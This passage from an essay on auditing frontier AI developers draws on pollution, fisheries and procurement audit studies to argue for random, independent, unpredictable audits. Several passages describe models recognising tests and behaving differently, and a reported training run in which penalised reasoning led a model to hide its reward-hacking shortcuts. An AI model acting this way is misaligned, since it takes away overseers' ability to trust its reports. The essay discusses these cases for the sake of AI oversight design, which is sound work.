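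| Dates | Reads the security and monitoring logs for those days | Safeguards that were off, or lapses in protecting model weights |
| Records of test runs and decisions | Compares them with what the report says | Unfavourable runs that the developer left out |

Choosing claims and models at random to audit is enough for promises that a developer keeps or breaks at the time of a release. Random audit dates are better for promises to do something continuously, such as protecting model weights, because security could be good in the week of the release and poor a month later, which an audit of claims or models would miss.

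For any of these, the developer should give the auditor a complete list before the draw. If it can add or remove test runs afterwards, it can keep the bad ones out of the sample. The draw could be public, like the CGU's lottery, so that neither the developer nor the auditor can influence it.

The Brazilian results suggest where more checking would help. A developer's duty to publish a framework is like the rules of the cash program, since outsiders can already see whether the developer has complied, so an auditor needs to spend very little time on it. An auditor also needs very little time for a test run independently by an outside evaluator, provided that the evaluator reports the results straight to the authority, as employers in Denmark report wages.

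Claims about which version of a model the developer tested, and when, are more like procurement. Outsiders can't verify them, but an auditor with a well-kept log can, so a higher chance of audit should make a developer more careful. Whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities is closer to the dispute over clinic hours. An auditor may be told that the testers did their best and have no way to prove otherwise. More frequent audits won't help much until developers have to record things an auditor can check, such as how many attempts the testers made, what tools they gave the model, and how many hours they spent.

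The results from Gujarat are a reason not to choose every check at random. A few test results matter far more than the rest, especially those used to determine whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. An auditor should check these for every major release, along with anything an employee or watchdog has raised in a credible complaint.

Most of the warning signs in AI come from the developer itself, and an auditor who looked only at models with worrying scores would miss those that scored low because of weak testing. Factories have less control over what a regulator suspects, because neighbours can see smoke and smell a polluted river. The share of audits chosen at random should therefore probably be larger for AI developers than for factories, though no experiment shows how large.

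### How often to audit

An annual audit is slow compared with the pace of model releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. If one developer kept up that pace, a yearly audit would cover about three models, and the developer might have replaced the oldest before the auditor arrived.

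Gomez and colleagues consider annual, half-yearly, quarterly and continuous audits, and quick reviews prompted by events. They write about internal auditors, who report to a company's board, but an outside auditor faces the same choices. They argue that conclusions about models' behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards and the models themselves change. Access controls, logging and monitoring change more slowly, and the rules about who may approve a release change least. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they seem reasonable.

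An auditor should check claims about a model at each major release, security and monitoring on random dates several times a year, and decision-making rules once a year. The checks on models would be the most expensive because they need scarce specialists and can delay a release, which is another reason to examine only the most important results before the release.

An audit can deter a violation even if it comes after the release. Brazilian auditors usually examined the previous two or three years of spending, and Uruguayan tax audits cover three years. In Uruguay, the letters with audit statistics also led firms to pay 38% more tax for earlier months, though from a low base. A developer that expects an auditor to reopen last year's reports might also correct an error before anyone finds it. Later audits can have this effect only if the developer has to keep the test logs and the tested version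 of the model for several years.

A late audit can't undo the release of a dangerous model, however. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, somebody needs to discover that before the release, and a fine two years later is a poor substitute. For a developer with three major releases a year, a workable schedule might be a short check before each release, limited to the results that the release decision depends on, followed by an audit of a random selection of the remaining claims, and perhaps four unannounced inspections of the security logs during the year.

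## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Careful sampling deters nobody if the auditor finds a violation and leaves it out of the report. An auditor hired by the firm it checks has a reason to do that, because the firm can hire somebody else next year if it dislikes the report. In Gujarat, auditors who worked for the factories they audited falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When researchers and the state regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false reports fell by about 80% and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution.

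Most arrangements for auditing frontier developers still let the developer choose the auditor. They differ more in who pays, who can cut passages from the report, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

### How Gujarat's factories bought audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting industrial waste flow into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to submit a private audit every year, in addition to the regulator's own inspections, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, the nonprofit that helped fund the later experiment.

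The rules looked strict. Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons of the year, measure its air and water pollution, and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors for filing false reports and close plants that did not file a report.

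But the plants chose their auditors and negotiated the price. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors therefore probably didn't take all the measurements they reported. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

### Four changes at once

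Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules.

| | Control group | Treatment group |
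|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, accurate auditors earned more |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but they didn't know which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges had no stake in the audit business at these plants, because the rules reserved it for private firms.

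In the first year, the auditors faced no stated penalty for a bad result, though they may have feared losing the work. In the second year, the half whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next 25% earned 40,000 and the least accurate 25% earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants near the end of the second year to find out how accurate audits were under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or give the board the results, so the control auditors had no reason to behave differently.

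### What the auditors wrote down

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the colleges that did the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

The back-checks did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply or officials setting the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently, it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number slightly below the limit than to measure, even when the true number would have made the client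 look better.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points. Auditors in the control group also understated pollution levels by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system reduced that understatement by about 70%.

Some false reporting continued in the treatment group, where auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

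About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a given year, which could distort the comparison if the kinds of plants that didn't report differed between the groups. After the researchers reweighted the data to allow for this, the reduction in false compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

### The same auditors told different stories

The treatment group might have attracted better auditors, since the new system paid well above the market price and had more volunteers than it could use. To account for this, Duflo and colleagues looked at firms that worked in both groups at once and compared each firm's audits in one group with its audits in the other. There were 9 such firms out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second.

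The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the treatment group than at a plant that hired it. Its staff, equipment and finances were the same in both places, so differences between honest and dishonest firms can't explain the gap. The extra income can't explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check reading to allow for real differences in pollution, found a gap in the same direction, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

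Audit firms that told the truth under one set of incentives signed false reports under another in the same months, which suggests that choosing reputable auditors may not be enough to enforce AI safety commitments.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The evidence on individual changes is only suggestive. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants after a recent back-check there, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen anywhere.

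Independent assignment, adequate fees and back-checks probably depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would have to overcome the incentive to win business by being lenient. If an authority assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of measuring, auditors would keep inventing numbers. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

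### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of the effect depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. However, they believe the high readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

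The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The drop in pollution came from plants that had been far above the limits and remained above them. These plants also faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the board seldom closed or disconnected a plant that was slightly over a limit.

The researchers estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they had incomplete data on what plants spent on cleanup.

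In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the firm under audit hired the auditor, as in the old system. The White House accord now asks AI companies to hire their own auditors too. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a straw man, since anyone could have predicted that auditors would go easy on clients who chose and paid them. The direction of the result is indeed unsurprising. He added that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings.

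His objection is stronger against the size of the effect. In Gujarat, auditors initially charged less than the work cost, and the regulator hardly read their reports. Where auditors start out more honest, there is less false reporting to remove.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, new software then began assigning auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

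The plan the board approved included back-checks but not the accuracy bonus. 3ie announced in 2015 that auditors' work would be double-checked. Four years later, its brief reported that the checks at the plants had not begun and that officials were reviewing the audit reports. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. The brief suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

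Gujarat therefore kept random assignment and fixed fees, but the experiment did not test those two without the other parts of the reform. They remove the auditor's fear of losing a client, but they do little to stop a plant from bribing its assigned auditor, or an auditor from making up readings without visiting the plant. The checks on auditors' work, which were the part most likely to embarrass auditors, stalled.

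Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but changed nothing. India's national audit rules of 2025 create an agency to certify auditors and monitor their performance, and provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. However, firms may also hire auditors themselves. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that the rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the firms they audit but do not mention the conflict of interest that arises when those firms pay them. The rules leave fees to future government guidelines.

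### Who picks the auditors of AI developers

No current or proposed arrangement for frontier developers has all four parts of the Gujarat reform, and most have none.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who controls what comes out | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The auditor reports to a committee of the developer's board | The same committee |
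| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear; METR raises its own funds | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No outside inspector |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | OpenAI | Unclear | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No outside inspector |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer | Unclear for the public; auditors report to federal overseers | The licensing authority |
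| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five approved bodies | The developer | Unclear | The state's consumer-protection department |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The government | Presumably the government | Presumably the government | Unclear |

The accord comes closest to Gujarat's old system, because each company hires its own auditor and can replace one it finds too strict. A board committee with truly independent members might want to hear bad news, but it is still part of the company that the report would embarrass.

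Illinois goes a little further by forbidding fees that depend on the findings. This stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from giving next year's contract to a more lenient auditor, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

### METR and the embedded assessors

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

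These terms are much better than those of earlier reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of other non-public information. METR could disclose non-public information only with the developer's approval. This rule lets a developer keep an awkward fact out of the public report by withholding approval.

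Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their independence. Bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement and no law requires the company to keep them there.

OpenAI reached agreements with four groups in November, according to its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact material and request delays. OpenAI had already used outside testers for years. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes that work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular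 capability.

An assessor's scope can matter as much as its right to publish. If an assessor may examine only whether a model deceives its users, its report can be completely honest without covering whether the company skipped a biology test. Having four assessors helps if their scopes overlap, because one can notice what another missed or softened. If each covers a separate subject, none of them checks another's work.

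It is unclear whether either developer pays for the embedded work. METR, at least, has other money. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a client more easily than an audit firm in Ahmedabad could.

An auditor paid from a central pool may still fear losing access to a developer's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose authors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, acknowledges that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their access to future models. Evaluators need this access to do their work, whoever pays them. A central pool would therefore solve only part of the problem for AI. The auditor would also need a right of access that the developer can't withdraw after a bad report.

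Redactions are easier to deal with, because an auditor who has seen the redacted passages can say whether the cuts were reasonable and whether they hide anything important, without revealing what was cut. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, drew on a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. If the developer can redact the auditor's own report, it could also remove the auditor's statement about the redactions, so their agreement should protect that statement.

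### Would licensing be enough?

Several legislators want the state to license private auditors and let developers choose among them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how these auditors, which supporters call independent verification organizations, would work. The government would set safety outcomes, and the auditors would compete to certify that developers had achieved them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than an agency does and can update their standards faster than a legislature.

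The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a multi-year pilot. Certification there would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. A similar California bill, SB 813, failed this session, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

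Licensing gives the authority a way to punish a dishonest auditor, which Gujarat's old system also had. The board could withdraw auditors' certificates, and auditors faced limits on their workload and repeat business. They still filed many false reports because almost nobody checked their readings.

An invented example shows how an auditor's incentive to report honestly depends on the checks and on its number of clients. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million a year from a developer for another four years, and a damaging report would carry a 40% chance of losing the contract. Honesty would then cost the auditor $1.6 million on average. Suppose also that back-checks have a 20% chance of exposing a softened report, and that the authority would then withdraw the auditor's licence.

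| Situation | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of softening the report |
|---|---|---|
| One client, which chooses the auditor | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Three such clients | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
| One client, but an authority assigns the auditor for a fixed term and fee | Nothing | $0.8 million |

The auditor with a single client does better by softening its report, because its licence is worth only $4 million and the risk of losing it is small. With three clients, the licence is worth $12 million, which is enough to make honest reporting more profitable. There are so few frontier developers that many auditors could depend heavily on one or two of them, so licensing alone would be weaker here than in an industry with thousands of firms. If auditors are assigned, they no longer lose money by reporting honestly, and even modest checks are enough unless someone offers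 a bribe.

Financial markets offer some evidence that larger, more sophisticated auditors face the same pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This was not a randomized experiment, but rating agencies are closer to AI evaluators in size and skill than Gujarat's audit firms were.

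After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies but still let companies choose those auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. If this body repeats some of the auditors' work, it could provide the back-checks that licensing requires.

A government could use its own evaluators instead of private auditors. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The developer would neither choose nor pay them. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Officials can also be too friendly with an industry, especially if they hope to work in it later, so somebody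 would have to check their work too.

### The case for letting developers choose

The best argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluation of frontier models at specialized nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50. The six people now inside Anthropic would have been about 12% to 29% of that staff.

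These groups also specialize. SecureBio assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research concentrates on deception. A lottery across all of them could send experts on deception to judge a laboratory trial. Gujarat's auditors were more interchangeable because they all measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. AI systems could take over some of the work. However, Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a small simulation, suggests that AI auditors may also soften their verdicts when the other side offers an explanation but no new evidence.

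Developers must also trust an auditor with valuable secrets. An audit can make the world less safe if thieves can steal model weights or unreleased test results from the auditor. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer will probably show more to people it knows, and it may be less candid with an auditor it is forced to admit than with one it invites.

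Outside evaluators often get only days or weeks before a release, and a new team might spend most of that time learning how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues recognize this problem in financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

Finally, a strict auditor may be worth paying for if a developer wants to convince banks and governments, since a certificate that nobody believes is of little use. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. That was evidently not enough to keep auditors honest, but AI customers may look at audits more closely than Gujarat's regulator did.

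These are good reasons to be careful about who gets onto the list of auditors, but weaker reasons to let the developer pick from it. An authority could keep a separate list for each specialty, check every group's security before admitting it, and choose by lot among those qualified for the job. A developer could object to a group by showing a security problem or a conflict of interest. It should not be able to veto a group without showing either, because if only three groups can test for biological risks, one veto is enough to exclude the strictest.

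The auditor could be appointed for a non-renewable three-year term. It would have time to learn the developer's systems, and its reports could not affect whether it got another term. If only one group is qualified, random selection is impossible, but a fixed term and guaranteed access would still protect that group. The auditor could be paid from a levy on all large developers. Brundage and colleagues list this among several alternatives to payment by the developer, but they recommend more research before choosing one because there is little evidence on how well they work.

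The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can corrupt a whole system, and that changing their incentives can repair much of the damage. But it was a single two-year experiment on small factories, and the auditors measured things that a second team could easily measure again. I still expect the direction of the effect to carry over to AI.

 The size of the effect could be very different.

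### Making insurers do the checking

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks has to pay the claims out of its own capital, so it has a reason to assess those risks accurately. It could send its own auditors and charge careless developers more. Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers natural employers for auditors for the same reason.

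This would work best for harms that are fairly common and have an identifiable victim, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. An insurer could learn from each claim which safeguards matter and adjust its prices. But the company at fault must be legally liable, or there is nothing to insure. The draft SAFE AI Act would help by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

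An insurer's incentives are much weaker for rare disasters, because it never pays more than the policy's limit. Suppose that skipping a biology test adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, so society should be willing to spend a good deal to discover the omission. If the policy covers only $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is $100,000, and it would not pay more than that for an audit.

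The developer would also choose its insurer, and might prefer one that asks few questions. A careless insurer eventually loses money on ordinary risks, but with rare disasters it could collect premiums for decades before a claim exposes its mistake. Some insurers may not want the business. Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests.

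An insurer also wants to know how likely it is to pay a claim, which is a different question from whether the developer kept its promises. If a developer misreports a test on a model that turns out to be harmless, the insurer loses nothing and has little reason to tell the public. Compulsory insurance could therefore fund useful scrutiny of everyday risks, but checking whether developers report their tests truthfully would still require an auditor whose job is to publish its findings.

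## How do the audited adapt to audits?

An honest auditor can still miss a violation if the firm knows when she will come and what she will examine. Researchers have found people breaking rules between inspections and moving violations to places where inspectors don't look. In at least one country, audits also discouraged officials from using a better way of working because that method gave auditors more to criticize. AI developers could respond in all these ways. The evidence suggests that an authority should announce its rules and that it will audit, but keep the audit dates and samples secret.

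### Learning the timetable

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran an experiment with the national fish service during the 2015 ban. Fish sellers there travel in groups between outdoor markets, visiting each on set days of the week. A lottery assigned 83 groups to inspections and left 23 without any. It also decided whether inspectors kept to a fixed schedule or varied their days, and whether they came once a week or more often. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

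The researchers measured what sellers did when no inspector was around by sending mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Before the inspections began, about 43% of sellers in the control markets were offering it. Inspections on a fixed schedule cut the share of stalls selling hake by 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while unpredictable inspections cut it by 19 points. The 19-point estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 1 point to 38, but the difference between the two schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036).

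Sellers seem to have worked out which markets the inspectors skipped. The same seller was more likely to offer hake in places and on weekdays where she had not met an inspector. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized one because the fish service chose which markets to visit within each group's route.

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan learned in a similar way. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned police stations to hold drunk-driving checkpoints either at the best place for catching drunk drivers or at a place drawn from the best three. The fixed checkpoints also kept to the same day each week, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the 90 days after it. The rotating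 checkpoints produced most of this gain, with accidents falling by 35% around those stations, while the fixed checkpoints had no clear effect.

At the fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they returned. Many drivers had probably changed roads, so police could not tell from arrests alone whether drunk driving had fallen. Similarly, an AI auditor who finds fewer violations each year cannot tell from that alone whether violations have become rarer or have moved to areas the auditor doesn't check.

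Large organizations can also time their behaviour around audits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air monitors run on only one day in six and has published the calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure the air around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the cycle. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days.

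This was not a randomized experiment, but a six-day cycle doesn't line up with the working week or the seasons, so an innocent explanation is hard to find. The gap also disappeared when a monitor closed, and there was none at sites with daily monitoring. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had been clean. Local governments, which face penalties if their county fails, may have helped coordinate the response. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less.

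The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found pollution about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that measured every third day, where Zou had found almost no gap. Its results for sites that measured every sixth day were inconclusive, and it did not find malicious behaviour at any particular site. Still, the EPA agreed to restrict who receives the monitoring calendar and to screen monitoring sites against other measurements.

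The inspector general also found pollution about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. These monitors have no scheduled days off, so a monitoring schedule can't explain the gap. Local agencies could be switching them off when they expect bad air, though equipment failures might explain some of the gap.

An AI developer could take similar advantage of a predictable audit. If the auditor came every March, the developer could tighten access to its model weights in February and relax it in April. It could also release its riskiest model in April, 11 months before the next audit. Zou's results suggest that auditors should watch a developer most closely when it is near one of its own limits, and that they should treat missing records as seriously as bad ones. If the system that monitors a model's internal use was off for six hours, the auditor should find out who turned it off and what the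 model was doing.

Another problem with auditing AI is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only while it was running. Volkswagen's engineers designed that software to cheat, but a model could learn similar behavior in training without its developer intending it. A surprise visit to the company wouldn't help if the model could still recognize the test.

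### Fish in the cooler

In Chile, inspections also led some sellers to hide or freeze their fish. Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points. The share selling any hake, including hidden or frozen fish, fell by only 13 points, which was not statistically significant. Some sellers kept the fish in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said it was from August, before the ban, and inspectors were much less likely to fine them. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected markets were hiding or freezing it.

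More frequent inspections may even have deterred sellers less than weekly ones. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and more frequent visits by only 7, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the smaller effect with a model in which each visit makes another inspection seem more likely but also teaches the seller how inspectors search.

In the deterrence condition, a visit raises the perceived audit probability q but lowers the detection rate d. Suppose a seller expects an inspection on 20% of days and inspectors find her hake 90% of the time, so her chance of getting caught on a given day is 18%. If more visits raise the expected inspection rate to 40% but teach her enough that inspectors find the hake only 40% of the time, her chance of getting caught falls to 16%.

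In the model, the advantage of fewer visits is temporary. Once all the sellers know the tricks, those inspected more sell less. So auditors should keep changing how they search rather than visit less often. Adaptation can also take much longer than a month. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to monitor nurses in India that worked at first but had no effect after 18 months, because health officials had undermined it.

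A campaign that told shoppers about the ban cut hake sales by about 13 points (though p was about 0.08), roughly as much as the inspections did. Sellers in markets that had the campaign but no inspections did not hide or freeze fish. Hiding hake protects sellers from inspectors, but without inspections it only makes the fish harder to sell.

People can also offset an audit by changing something it doesn't check. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention that when Ecuador's tax authority got better information about firms' revenues, the firms reported higher costs and paid no more tax. In the road projects Olken studied, more of the jobs went to officials' relatives once auditors were checking the money.

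*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports a comparable result from a Google training run. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In this run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall in open discussion did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

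This episode was a training accident rather than an audit, and it could happen without the model fearing punishment. Training strengthens whatever behavior avoids the penalty, and a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of what it writes. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

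If auditors start counting the suspicious passages in a model's reasoning, developers will have a motive to train the model not to write them. An auditor who relies on this evidence should therefore check the training records for any penalty on such passages, and compare what the model wrote with what it did.

A developer can also shift risk to areas that auditors don't examine. If they examine only public releases, it can use its riskiest model internally for months. If they examine only the results of biology tests, it can move staff from cybersecurity testing to improve those results. No one has measured how often either happens. An auditor could guard against both by drawing some of its checks from all of the developer's commitments, including those on subjects that seemed unimportant the year before.

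### A score of 49%

A numerical limit gives a developer a target to aim just below. Gallagher reports that xAI, which set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. She calls this an "honesty rate", but she presumably means the share of lies, since she puts it just below the limit. xAI had earlier exempted a coding model that scored 71.9%. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

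We can't infer much from that 49% alone. xAI might have run the test many times and published the best result, or trained the model on similar questions. But it might also have made the model more honest until it passed, which is what a limit is supposed to encourage. Or the model might have scored 49% without any such effort, as some models will.

The score is also weak evidence that the model meets the limit. Suppose a model would lie on 51% of all questions of a certain kind. On a test of 1,000 such questions, it would still lie on 49% or fewer of them about one time in ten. If the developer ran the test five times with new questions and published only the lowest score, the chance of a published score that low would be about 40%.

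In Gujarat, researchers could tell that auditors were inventing readings because hundreds of the auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, while the back-check readings did not. A single AI model's score cannot show such a pattern. Ten scores from different models, all close to a limit and all on the permitted side, would be harder to attribute to chance. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, all ten would fall on the permitted side about once in 1,000 times.

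Even then, honest developers that kept improving each model until it barely passed would produce the same pattern. To tell the difference, an auditor would need the results of the earlier runs and a test that the developer had not seen.

### When careful work attracts more criticism

Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through an open auction or directly from a supplier they choose. The government had been encouraging auctions because they are more competitive and transparent. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits led officials to hold fewer auctions and sign more direct contracts. More of the contracts went to firms that had sold to the same body before, and there was some evidence that prices rose.

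The national comptroller audited a larger share of the public bodies above certain cutoffs in its selection process, and the researchers compared bodies just above a cutoff with those just below. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment, even though the audits were not assigned by lottery.

The auditors' checklist explains this. It contained 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions, but only four to seven for a direct contract. If each check had a 2% chance of finding a mistake, auditors would have a 66% chance of finding at least one in an auction that went through all 53 checks, and about a 10% chance in a direct contract that went through five. The real gap was smaller, but auctions still went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors detected twice as many infractions in them.

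Formal punishment was rare, but 73% of the procurement officers who answered a survey thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. They worried about their careers and reputations. An audit that imposes no fines can therefore still change behaviour, including in ways its designers don't want. Chile's comptrollers had expected audits to increase the use of auctions, if they affected it at all.

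Officials can also protect themselves by doing less. Diaz (2023) argues in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash* that Brazilian mayors cut spending to avoid giving voters a reason to remove them. Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros raised a related worry about Brazilian health services in an abstract reprinted in DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016). If officials deliver services partly because they can take a cut, stopping the theft may weaken their reason to deliver.

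Lichand's later research concluded that past audits had harmed health services and outcomes. Officials may have lost the bribes that motivated them, or feared that auditors would fault them for procurement mistakes. But *Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality* (Ramos, Nichter and colleagues, 2022) seems to point the other way, and Zamboni and Litschig found no effect on health care when they raised the audit risk. The harm to health is therefore much less certain than the shift away from auctions in Chile.

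AI audits could easily repeat the Chilean mistake, because they may measure each developer against a framework it wrote itself. Suppose one developer makes 60 specific promises and keeps 57, while another makes six vague ones and keeps them all. An auditor who counts deviations will report three for the first company and none for the second, which gives the first company's lawyers a good argument for removing its specific promises.

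Something like this may already have happened. According to Gallagher, a critic of the AI companies, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. She writes that the framework, designed to satisfy the law, defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The company's more detailed commitments stayed in a voluntary policy. Gallagher doesn't show that fear of enforcement caused the decision, but a company would have a clear incentive to keep its detailed commitments voluntary even if it meant to honor them all.

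The same problem could affect safety testing. A developer that runs 20 tests is more likely to find something embarrassing than one that runs five. If auditors and the press treat each bad result as a failure, the easiest response is to run fewer tests.

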